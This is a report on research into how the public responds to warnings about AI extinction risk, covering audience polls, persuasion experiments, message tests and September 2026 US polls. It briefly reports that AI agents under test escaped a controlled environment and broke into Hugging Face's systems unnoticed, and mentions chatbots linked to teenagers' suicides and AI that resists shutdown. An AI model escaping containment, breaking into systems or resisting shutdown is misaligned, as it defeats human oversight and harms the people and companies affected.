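In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes and then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist. Kestin raised objections, including that language models may be better placed to understand human goals because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

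Kestin and Soares polled the audience before and after the event, and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people attended and 89 completed both polls. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (54) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it.

The share of participants who felt very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%. Before the talk, 93% already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, so overall agreement had little room to grow, but the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

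The table divides the audience by how much they said they knew about the arguments beforehand. It leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Knowledge before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

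The averages are rough because people chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. A change from 59% to 61% would count as 20 points, while a change from 61% to 79% would count as zero.

All the groups began with similar estimates, so different starting points don't explain why newcomers moved further. However, people rated their earlier knowledge only after the talk, and those who had just changed their minds might well have felt that they had known very little before. The fall among experts is based on two people, and Kestin and Soares treat it as tentative.

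Other evidence suggests that people who know the arguments are hard to persuade. Field's short texts had no clear effect on the AI experts who read them. In a separate project, forecasters who feared an AI catastrophe and forecasters who doubted there would be one worked together to find out why they disagreed. The doubters' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's from 25% to 20%, so most of the gap remained.

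The Harvard result is probably weak evidence about the public. The audience chose to attend a talk with that title, and 57% of them already put the risk at 40% or more before it began. There was no comparison group, and some attendees may have felt they ought to give a higher answer after listening to Soares for an hour, although the polls were anonymous.

The wording of the question also limits what we can learn about helplessness from the answers. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". A listener who goes on to organise for a treaty, which she expects to cut the risk to 5%, could have given the same answer of 80% as a listener who sees no point in doing anything.

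### When people also read the other side

The Harvard audience became more worried on average despite hearing objections. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, found nearly the opposite when it tested written arguments on the American public. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes its four informal polls of about 570 people in total. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of ten arguments or a control text, and then estimated it again.

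The arguments resembled those in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. One of the ten is that humans will build highly capable AI systems with their own goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and lose control of the future to these systems. A counterargument printed underneath is that it is unclear whether AI systems will tend to have bad goals.

In the first poll, far more people lowered their estimates than raised them, even though the arguments were meant to show that AI is dangerous. AI Impacts thinks the counterarguments were responsible, since adding them reversed the direction of the effect. It suggests that future surveys follow each counterargument with a response, to test whether the original argument then has an effect.

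That may explain the difference from Harvard, since Soares could answer each objection as Kestin raised it, whereas someone who reads an argument and then a counterargument finishes with the objection still in mind. The order in which people hear two experts could matter as much as what they say. This is a guess, because the two audiences were so different and AI Impacts compared separate polls rather than randomly assigned groups within one experiment.

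The argument from expert opinion changed people's estimates least in the intended direction, which surprised AI Impacts because people cite experts so often in public. The arguments that worked best described ordinary human processes getting out of control, for instance because of the speed of change. But people found none of the arguments very compelling. All of them, including the control text, averaged between 2 and 3 on a five-point scale.

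Expert opinion may have had a weak effect partly because many people start with higher estimates than the experts, as polls in 2023 suggested. Someone who starts at the public's median of 15% and learns that the researchers' median is 5% has a good reason to lower her estimate. If she had assumed that experts dismissed the risk, the same figure might lead her to raise it.

### Fear, hope and belief in regulation

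Most of these studies measure only beliefs. For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger also asked participants about policy and what they intended to do. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles on AI risk.

All three articles warned that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if someone misused them or they got out of control. The fear version covered only these risks. The hope version was more optimistic and also described promising efforts to reduce them, while the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

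| Outcome | Effect of the articles | What higher answers went with |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived extinction risk | Highest after the fear article, then the mixed one, then the hope one | Fear, and finding the article credible |
| A federal agency to regulate AI | Higher after all three, with no significant difference between them | Fear, credibility, and believing that regulation would work |
| A six-month pause on some AI development | Highest after the fear article | Fear, being older and being female; hope went with lower support |
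| Intention to read or talk about the risk | Slightly higher after the fear and hope articles | Either emotion |

The fear article had its clearest effect at the ends of the scale. Of the people who read it, 9% rated the risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. If the four groups were about the same size, that is 27 people compared with six. Those who read the article were also a third as likely as the control group to rate the risk as extremely low.

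The fear article raised perceived risk even though readers found it less credible than the others. Roniger's analysis suggests that frightening people raised perceived risk, but their lower trust in the article offset some of the increase. To illustrate with invented numbers, an article that adds 1.0 point through fear and loses 0.3 through distrust has a net gain of 0.7, while a more sober version that adds 0.9 and loses 0.1 gains 0.8. A writer could therefore raise perceived risk further by leaving out the least believable paragraph, even if it is the most frightening one.

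Readers supported regulation more if they felt more fear, if they thought regulation would be effective and, again, if they found the article credible. Readers of the hope article gave higher ratings for effectiveness and credibility, which Roniger thinks at least partly explains why average support was highest in that group. This fits Witte's model, in which frightened people also need to believe in a remedy. But the group's lead in support was small enough to be chance. It is therefore too strong to conclude, as in an automatic summary under Roniger's post, that the hopeful appeal creates greater support for regulation.

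The last step is uncertain, as in the gateway belief experiments, because someone who already wanted a federal agency would be inclined to say it would work.

Still, making people more afraid may not increase their support for regulation. In a comment on her results, Roniger notes that Republicans already perceived more risk but supported regulation less. They seem to object to regulation itself, perhaps because they distrust federal agencies in general, and a more alarming article wouldn't change that.

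Support for regulation may also be unusually easy to raise. Roniger took her question from the April 2023 poll in which 70% of Americans were already in favour. In May 2024, another experiment gave some of its roughly 3,000 American participants a mock news article about AI's risks to things like jobs, education and privacy, rather than extinction. The article raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. An article on AI's benefits didn't lower it. The article about risks also made readers less confident that science solves problems instead of creating new ones, which could make them doubt safety research as a remedy.

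Support for the pause, a different kind of remedy, followed fear more closely. Hopeful readers may have supported it less because they thought the efforts they had just read about would be enough. The essay *Fear and Collective Efficacy Under Abstract Risk* speculates that many people who work on AI safety favour a worldwide moratorium because it is the only immediate solution that looks effective. If that also applies to the public, fear and response efficacy would both increase support for a pause, and researchers would have to ask people how well they think a pause would work to separate the two effects.

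Roniger found no sign that fear made readers turn away from the subject, although Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that people avoid extinction warnings partly because they don't want to think about dying. Readers of the fear article were more likely than the control group to say that they would look for more information and start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. But the effects were small, and participants reported only what they intended to do.

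The experiment used only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. Roniger says she tested too many things without robust hypotheses, and asks readers to interpret the results with caution. Her dissertation was unpublished when she described it. She did the work before 2025, so the participants had heard less about AI than people have now.

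Campaigners have since tried messages that end with a remedy. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women responded well to a story about AI's dangers that supported safety guardrails. No group heard the same story without the guardrails, so nobody can tell whether including them helped.

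### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to combine disputed estimates of extinction risk with a remedy. Each of the nearest ones lacks something:

- *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* covers expert agreement and a form of collective efficacy, but for beneficial AI.
- *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe risks. The other packets varied the type of AI and whether the language made it sound human, not the probability of a catastrophe.
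- Hoes and Gilardi measured whether people would sign a petition, but their article reports only how people rated AI's capabilities and the likelihood and impact of its effects.
- *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) is about action, as its title says, but with AI as the persuader and not as the danger.

The essay on fear and collective efficacy comes closest to stating what such an experiment should test. It argues that policymakers who think AI risk is severe, but lack confidence in expert consensus or regulatory tools, will tend to put off decisions. Voters might do the same. The essay is presented as theoretical and offers no data for this claim.

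A suitable experiment would have six main groups, all of which would read the same short explanation of how AI might cause extinction. A third of the participants in these groups would then read that two experts both estimate the risk at 10%, a third that both put it somewhere between 1% and 19%, and a third that one expert says 1% and the other says 19%. The midpoint is always 10%, so the groups would differ in how imprecise the estimates are or whether they conflict, but not in the average estimate.

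Half of the people in each third would also read why a particular bill would reduce the risk and how many people had already asked Congress to pass it. This added text combines response efficacy with collective efficacy, and a larger experiment could test the two separately. A seventh group would read about something unrelated.

Everyone could then write to their representative, and the researchers would deliver the letters, as Goldwert and colleagues did for climate change. The form would have to name the bill for all seven groups. Otherwise the people who had read about it might write more often because they knew what to ask for. Questions about perceived risk and efficacy would come after the letter so that they couldn't affect who wrote one. The answers would help distinguish people who didn't write because they doubted the danger from those who believed in it but felt helpless.

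The next table gives invented results for four of the groups under two theories. In the first, disagreement leaves people unsure what to do, and telling them about a credible remedy resolves that uncertainty. In the second, people who hear experts disagree about the danger conclude that nobody understands it well enough to fix it, so they distrust the remedy too.

| What people read | Letters if a remedy solves the problem | Letters if the doubt spreads to the remedy |
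|---|---|---|
| One agreed estimate | 40% | 40% |
| One agreed estimate and a remedy | 47% | 47% |
| Conflicting estimates | 36% | 36% |
| Conflicting estimates and a remedy | 47% | 37% |

The two theories predict different results only in the last row. Researchers have so far run experiments on disagreement alone or on remedies alone, which would give the same result under both theories. The groups that read a range would show whether any fall in letter writing came from the experts' disagreement or just from their uncertainty.

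The experiment would also have to be large. If about 40% of people write letters and disagreement reduces the benefit of the remedy by 5 percentage points, researchers would need about 3,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that reduction. The six main groups would need about 18,000 people in total, fewer than Goldwert and colleagues recruited but far more than a master's student could afford to recruit.

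The description of the remedy would be difficult to write, because experts disagree about remedies too, and an honest description of the bill would have to mention that. Researchers could add a group that reads about experts who agree on the danger but disagree about the bill.

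## Extinction warnings compared with messages about jobs, children and present harms

Campaigners for AI regulation can warn about extinction, lost jobs or chatbots that harm children, and ask for many of the same laws in each case. In October 2025, the Seismic Foundation (a non-profit that promotes responsible AI), Blue State (an agency) and the Centre for Future Generations (a think tank) tested which of these subjects Americans find most compelling. Americans found jobs and children the most compelling and extinction the least.

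### Eighteen messages on six themes

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. A sample of 1,063 Americans compared the messages in an online survey on 20 and 21 October. The team weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

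The survey used maximum difference scaling to find the messages most likely to make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the person picked the most compelling and the least compelling. This forced choice separates the messages better than ordinary rating scales, where many people give everything high marks.

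Each person saw each message about three times, for a total of about 3,500 showings per message. A simple way to score a message is to take the percentage of showings in which people picked it as most compelling and subtract the percentage in which they picked it as least compelling. A message picked as most compelling 1,200 times and least compelling 500 times would score 34% − 14% = 20 points. A score of zero would mean people made both picks equally often.

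The three messages about children did about equally well, so that theme seems to depend least on wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and extinction as the least persuasive. One message lowered the average for the mental health theme: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme would have averaged about zero.

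Extinction ranked last or second to last of the six themes in most groups, and fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's abstract slightly overstates this result when it calls extinction the weakest theme "across all demographics".

### What a ranking can't show

This method compares messages only with one another, without a control group that sees no message. Suppose four messages would persuade an extra 6, 5, 4 and 3 people in every hundred to sign a petition. The fourth would rank last even though it works. If the messages instead deterred 3, 4, 5 and 6 people in every hundred from signing, the ranking would be the same even though all four reduced support. The test therefore can't show that extinction warnings paralyse people, or even that they fail. Roniger's experiment, which did have a control group, found no sign that a frightening article made readers turn away.

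Nobody in the test signed a petition or contacted a representative. People only judged which message would move them, and they may have been wrong or wanted to be seen as caring about children.

An average can also hide a small group that cares intensely. Suppose a message about jobs would lead 3% of adults to write to Congress, while a message about extinction would lead 5% to write but seem absurd to everyone else. The jobs message would probably rank higher, but the extinction message would produce more letters. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that early warnings of mortal danger moved the people who now work on AI safety, and suggest that these people are unusual. A campaign that needs a few thousand committed volunteers might be trying to reach people like them.

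Three messages are a small sample of what anyone could say about extinction, and the therapist message shows how much one unpopular sentence can affect a theme's average. The same team wrote all 18 messages and had already argued for campaigning on nearer harms. It kept the messages similar in length, but another team might have written better ones about extinction.

### Do people shut out reminders of death?

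Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why extinction messages do badly. One is that people avoid thinking about their own deaths. This draws on terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed in 1986. According to the theory, people control their anxiety about dying by holding on to shared values that give life a purpose beyond survival, and they defend those values more strongly when reminded of death. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will catch people's attention, but most will then dismiss it.

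In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own deaths and others write about something neutral, such as watching television. After a distracting task, everyone rates two essays, one that praises their country and one that criticises it. The theory predicts that people who wrote about death will favour the patriotic essay more than the other group does.

Large replications have cast doubt on this result. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) reports an attempt by 21 American laboratories with more than 2,200 participants. About half followed a procedure developed with advice from the original researchers, and the rest worked out their own from the published article. Neither group found the effect. Klein and colleagues don't conclude that the effect is unreal. They collected the data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's first election, and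 one of the original researchers had said they wouldn't run the study at that time. But *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports further failed replications.

*Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025) reviewed more than 600 studies and applied several statistical methods that correct for the tendency to publish only positive results. The methods often gave conflicting answers. The review concludes that some effects are real, but that most studies were too small and many individual findings may be spurious. It advises researchers to expect a correlation of about 0.18. A study needs roughly 240 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size, but some published studies had as few as 17.

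The theory's starting point, that a reminder of death brings death to mind, has better evidence. In *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025), 22 laboratories in 11 countries asked about 3,400 people to write about either their own death or dental pain. Some then filled in incomplete words such as "COFF _ _", which could become "coffee" or "coffin". Writing about death led people to produce more death-related words, particularly if they did the word task straight away. The experiment didn't test whether people then defended their values or rejected a message.

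Even if the theory is right, it doesn't clearly predict how people will respond to a warning about AI, and Trippenbach and colleagues say they have no direct experimental evidence on this. A voter who already distrusts technology companies might defend her values by demanding stricter laws. Their results also raise a problem for the theory, because messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also involve mass death, did better than messages about inequality. Health campaigns tell smokers that they could die, and such warnings are persuasive on average.

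### Exponential growth and personal experience

The second proposed reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. A quantity that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Someone who expects the same absolute increase every six months would predict only elevenfold growth. A person who makes this mistake about AI may find a scenario of rapid self-improvement absurd.

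This bias is well established, but it can't easily explain the ranking, because mass unemployment from AI also depends on fast progress and messages about jobs did best. Perhaps people only need to picture slightly better software to fear for their jobs, but have to imagine many doublings to fear extinction. The survey had no question about how fast people expected AI to improve, so it can't test this.

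The third reason is that extinction by AI has no connection to anything people have lived through. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues apply this finding about memory to political engagement, which is plausible but a big step. Focus group participants kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two American teenagers who died by suicide after becoming attached to chatbots or confiding in them. Parents can imagine losing a child that way without understanding superintelligence.

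Personal experience probably explains more of the ranking than death or exponential growth does, but there are exceptions. Mental health is a very personal subject, and the message told as a personal story did worst within its theme. Messages about children ranked second even among people without children. Events can also give people an example that they lack from their own experience. In September 2026, a former AI company researcher's warning of extinction spread further than earlier ones, and Fortune (2026) suggested that a recent break-in by AI agents had given people a tangible case of AI going rogue.

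### A private worry about work

Trippenbach and colleagues found in focus groups that participants cared deeply about work but rarely connected the risk to their jobs with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position.

People can respond to a warning about jobs without acting politically, which complicates the claim that jobs messages have the greatest potential to mobilise them. An accountant who learns to use AI because she fears losing her job has high self-efficacy, but she hasn't put any pressure on the government, and she might come to see retraining as the whole solution. People have no comparable way to protect themselves individually from extinction.

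The survey and focus group results can both be true. A petition about jobs makes a connection to politics that people don't make on their own, and they may gladly sign it. A jobs campaign would then need to explain why the threat to jobs is a problem for Congress, as well as what AI might do to accountants. Child safety may need less explanation, since parents already expect the law to protect children from dangerous products.

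The people most willing to act aren't always those with the most at stake personally. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe and identified five groups close to taking civic action on AI. Members of one group, the "World Guardians", vote and sign petitions at high rates. They think their own jobs are relatively safe but worry about society and future generations. A message about other people's children or humanity's future might work better with them than one about their own careers.

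### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics object to extinction warnings even if the warnings get attention. They claim that such talk draws attention away from present harms, and researchers call this claim the "distraction hypothesis". In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", a passage that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes.

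*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lists ways in which talk of extinction might distract from present harms, such as by increasing hype and investment in AI or by prompting companies to steer public discussion towards the future. For each of these, a critic has to show that the effect occurs, that talk of extinction causes it, and that it reduces efforts against present harms. Investment in AI has grown, for example, but investors hoping for profits would have put money into AI anyway.

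Hoes and Gilardi tested whether the warnings make people less concerned about present harms. They ran three preregistered experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Besides the catastrophe and control groups, one group read about present harms and another about AI's benefits. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that what the groups read would differ in content but not in style.

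The catastrophe headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. The next table shows what they did to ratings of present harms.

| What people judged about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
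| Their likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Their likelihood within ten years | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Their impact if they occur | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Their impact if they occur | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three of the 69 tests would look significant at the usual 5% threshold.

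Six of the seven estimates are positive, so catastrophe headlines might make people slightly more concerned about present harms, but only one estimate is clear. The only sign of distraction is the fall in perceived impact in May. That fall did not appear in the larger June experiment, but the June experiment included no British participants, so an effect confined to Britain is still possible.

People also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them, whichever headlines they had seen. They rated the impact of both as about equal, which is surprising because existential harms could include human extinction. The ten-point scale may have left too little room at the top to express the difference, or people may not have pictured what the existential statement meant.

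These results are strong evidence against the idea that ordinary readers stop caring about bias or lost jobs when they learn about extinction risk. However, they don't measure competition for time or money. Someone can rate two dangers eight out of ten and still have only one free evening to campaign on either. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes carefully says that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

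Institutions might still neglect present harms even if the public doesn't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, describing an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. It treats the effects on funding and regulators' attention as an open question. The evidence from late 2023 is mixed. Most of the sessions on risk at the Bletchley Park summit dealt with extreme dangers, but President Biden's executive order also covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Nobody can know what the summit or the order would have covered without the extinction warnings.

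Messages about jobs and children could also distract from extinction risk, because people who hear only about those harms might come to think they are the whole problem. Campaigners who hope to reduce extinction risk by talking about nearer harms have more reason to test for this than to test whether extinction warnings distract from present harms, as Hoes and Gilardi did.

### Using nearer harms to build demand for regulation

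Trippenbach and colleagues want to reduce catastrophic risks too. They propose that campaigners begin with harms people already recognise. They think pressure from many different groups will create "policy demand", a general expectation that politicians should regulate AI.

The proposal depends on choosing laws that cover more than one danger. After a teenager's suicide, legislators could pass laws that require companies to test systems before release, allow independent auditors to inspect those systems, make developers liable for harm and protect whistleblowers. An inspectorate that starts by checking whether chatbots encourage self-harm could later use its staff, legal powers and access to companies to check whether a system helps people build weapons or resists being switched off.

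Trippenbach and colleagues cite environmental policy as a precedent, in which separate concerns about air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into a lasting agenda. They present this as an analogy, not a prediction. They also admit that legislators could stop at shallow measures such as parental controls or age limits, which might satisfy voters without creating any capacity to deal with larger dangers. Opponents could also dismiss the campaign as a moral panic.

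The strategy's main advantage is that voters don't have to agree on how likely extinction is. A mother who thinks the risk is zero and a researcher who puts it at 20% can both support independent audits. The mother is also less likely to feel helpless, because she can see legislators respond to particular cases and can tell whether a chatbot has changed.

### Telling people the full danger

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) prefers the opposite approach. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) says that it aims to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide, and that nothing less will prevent superhuman AI from destroying humanity.

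If MIRI is right, a campaign about jobs could win all its demands and still not prevent extinction. MIRI notes that politicians mostly compromise, and a compromise between a worldwide shutdown and business as usual might be a law on audits. Such a law would do real good against ordinary harms, but MIRI would expect it to save nobody from extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works at MIRI, argued in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that a demand this large can succeed only if policymakers realise that their own children will otherwise die. Someone worried about unemployment has no reason to accept the cost of a worldwide shutdown, since retraining or unemployment benefits would be cheaper.

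Nate Soares, MIRI's president, also thinks that advocates underestimate their audiences. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he advises people to say what they believe loudly and often. He argues that listeners take the danger less seriously when a speaker seems embarrassed, and respond better when the speaker presents it as an obvious threat. His claim is compatible with the message test, in which people read short statements with no speaker. But he bases it on his own conversations, and people who agree to talk with him about AI may be unusually receptive.

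The choice between the two strategies therefore depends partly on the disputed estimates, and two people who agree about how the public responds to each message could still choose differently. As an invented example, suppose both think a campaign about nearer harms has a 30% chance of winning a law on testing and audits, while a blunt campaign about extinction has a 2% chance of winning a worldwide halt. The first person puts extinction risk at 10% and thinks the law would lower it by one percentage point and the halt by eight. She would expect a reduction of 0.3 points (0.30 × 1) from the first campaign and 0.16 points (0.02 × 8) from the second, so she would campaign on nearer harms. The second person puts the risk at 90% and thinks the law would not lower it, while the halt would lower it by 80 points. He would expect no reduction from the first campaign and 1.6 points (0.02 × 80) from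 the second, so he would campaign on extinction.

### Candour

A message can also be effective but misleading. If a campaigner mainly fears extinction but talks only about jobs, voters may feel deceived when they find out, and her opponents would have good reason to tell them. Voters might then suspect that she exaggerated the threat to jobs.

A campaigner can choose which danger to talk about without lying. A doctor who worries more about cancer may urge a patient to quit smoking for the sake of his breathing, and she deceives him only if she denies the larger worry or invents the smaller one. Trippenbach and colleagues published their strategy openly, and they think the nearer harms are real. A campaigner could also tell a parents' group that she wants audits because chatbots have harmed children, and that the same auditors could look for much worse dangers that worry her too. The message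 test kept its themes separate, so it didn't measure whether such candour reduces support.

People at MIRI treat candour as a way of staying accountable. In a discussion of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, one of them wrote that others should penalise the organisation for bad predictions. He would rather argue directly about the reason for a shutdown than redirect people to a less central argument, and he would admit it if researchers made real progress on safety. A MIRI writer says in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* that engaging prose can make readers suspect a sales pitch and look for hidden motives.

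But people can be candid without repeating MIRI's message. Yudkowsky puts the risk above 90%, so "everyone dies" is a fair summary of his view. A researcher who puts it at 10%, the median in the latest AI Impacts survey, would be exaggerating if she said the same. She could honestly say that there is a one in ten chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, that colleagues disagree with her in both directions, and that one in ten is far too high. Her warning is less memorable than the slogan, and it reveals the dispute among experts that the slogan leaves out. But if she used the slogan because it attracts more attention, she would be no more candid than a campaigner who hides her fear of extinction by talking about jobs.

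## The United States in autumn 2026: warnings from inside the AI companies

The message tests of 2025 asked Americans to imagine an AI system that nobody could control, and a limited example occurred in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a controlled environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither company noticed at first. In September a researcher at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, publicly resigned because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that happening within the next decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*.

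Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development. He wanted independent auditors to examine the companies' safety standards and countries to agree on common rules, according to *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* from the Russian news agency Interfax. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also supported slowing down.

President Trump described talk of AI getting out of control as a sick conspiracy and argued that a slowdown would help China, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. He doesn't seem to have offered a probability of his own, so people who followed the argument heard the other side's estimates and his flat denial.

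### The September polls

Five national polls followed within weeks. The most direct question about extinction was in Politico's poll, which the London firm Public First conducted online with 2,064 adults on 13–15 September. When asked about the risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Interfax reports that another 15% thought the risk was very small, 7% thought there was none, and 15% couldn't say.

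Journalists added up the first three answers and correctly reported that a majority of Americans, 63%, see at least a moderate risk. But that majority depends on the middle option, which people may also pick when they have no opinion. Without it, 37% saw a large risk and 22% saw a very small one or none. The question had no time frame, and nobody knows what probability people meant by "moderate". Hubinger's 10% might seem moderate to one person and intolerable to another.

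Politico also found that 48% agreed that AI is "good enough" and that companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because of its benefits. Only 37% had called the risk significant or almost certain, so at least 11% of adults support a pause without rating the risk that high. They may worry about something else, such as jobs, or think that even a moderate risk of extinction is too much.

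Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters. In both groups, 17% chose "almost certain", according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). In the Paris experiment on conflicting experts, students were much less worried about a loss when one expert confidently put its chance at zero. Trump's denial may have reassured some of his supporters in the same way, but most of them still saw a danger. Only 44% of Trump voters supported a pause, compared with 58% of Harris voters.

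The other polls covered different topics. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey, and The Straits Times reports one by Reuters and Ipsos. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about human survival. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) presents a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds details about that poll.

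| Poll | Date in September | Adults | Danger | Pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico (The Express Tribune) | 13–15 | 2,064 | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| YouGov (CBS News) | 16–18 | 2,051 | Most worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | Most want to slow down, very few to stop completely |
| Reuters/Ipsos (The Straits Times) | Four days to the 20th | 1,277 | 39% think AI is having a negative impact on society, 11% a positive one | 55% call a slowdown good, 13% bad |
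| AP-NORC (Labow) | 24–28 | 2,140 | About 80% think it is very or extremely important that the government keeps AI under human control | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published on the 30th | – | 73% are very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |

The share of Americans who want to halt AI ranges from "very few" to nearly half, depending on the question. Politico's respondents had to choose between pausing and continuing, so they could not choose to slow down. When Quinnipiac and CBS offered that option, it was more popular than stopping. CBS also found that most people think the United States has to develop AI faster than China and expect AI to lead to medical breakthroughs, which are good reasons not to want it stopped. A campaigner who quotes only Politico's 48% would overestimate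 support for a halt, and an AI company that quotes only CBS would underestimate it.

When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so on their own. CBS found the same order. Someone who mainly fears criminals with powerful AI may think restricting access to it is enough, but Hubinger and his colleague were worried about something that could happen even if every user meant well.

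### Did the warnings change opinion?

Two of the polls repeated questions from earlier in the year. In September, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, about the same as in March, before the July break-in and the September warnings. Reuters and Ipsos found that the share who think AI is having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, the highest since they began asking in March.

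A rise of three points in a month could easily be chance. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin for the difference between them is √2 × 3, or about 4 points. The rise is consistent with the warnings having worried people, but it is too small to establish that they did.

Neither question is ideal for detecting the effect of an extinction warning. A person who believes AI will eventually kill her can still expect it to be useful at work until then, so she could answer Quinnipiac's question about daily life the same way before and after hearing Hubinger. Quinnipiac's question about survival would be more informative if there were a March result to compare it with. Politico's 63% also can't be compared directly with the 53% who thought in October 2025 that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, because the wording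 and the answer options differ.

Opinion has become more negative over a longer period. The share of adults under 30 who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47%, according to Gallup figures in The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*. Much of this period came before news of the break-in or the resignation, so slower influences, such as worry about jobs, probably explain much of the increase.

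Even a large jump in September would have been hard to interpret, because Americans heard about a real break-in, a resignation, an estimate of more than 10%, the executives' call to slow down and President Trump's denial within about ten weeks. In the Reuters/Ipsos sample, 69% said they had followed the news about the companies' call. If the break-in raised concern by eight points and Trump's denial lowered it by five, the polls would show a rise of three points, the same as if the break-in had raised concern by three and the denial had no effect. Only a randomised experiment could isolate the effect of disputed probabilities, and none of these polls was designed as one.

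### Believing the warning but not the company

More Americans thought AI leaders believed their own warnings than trusted those leaders. About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important. In Quinnipiac's poll, only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 29% had not much and 45% had none. If the same people had answered both polls, at least 24% of them would have thought the leaders sincere but had little or no trust in them (50 + 74 − 100).

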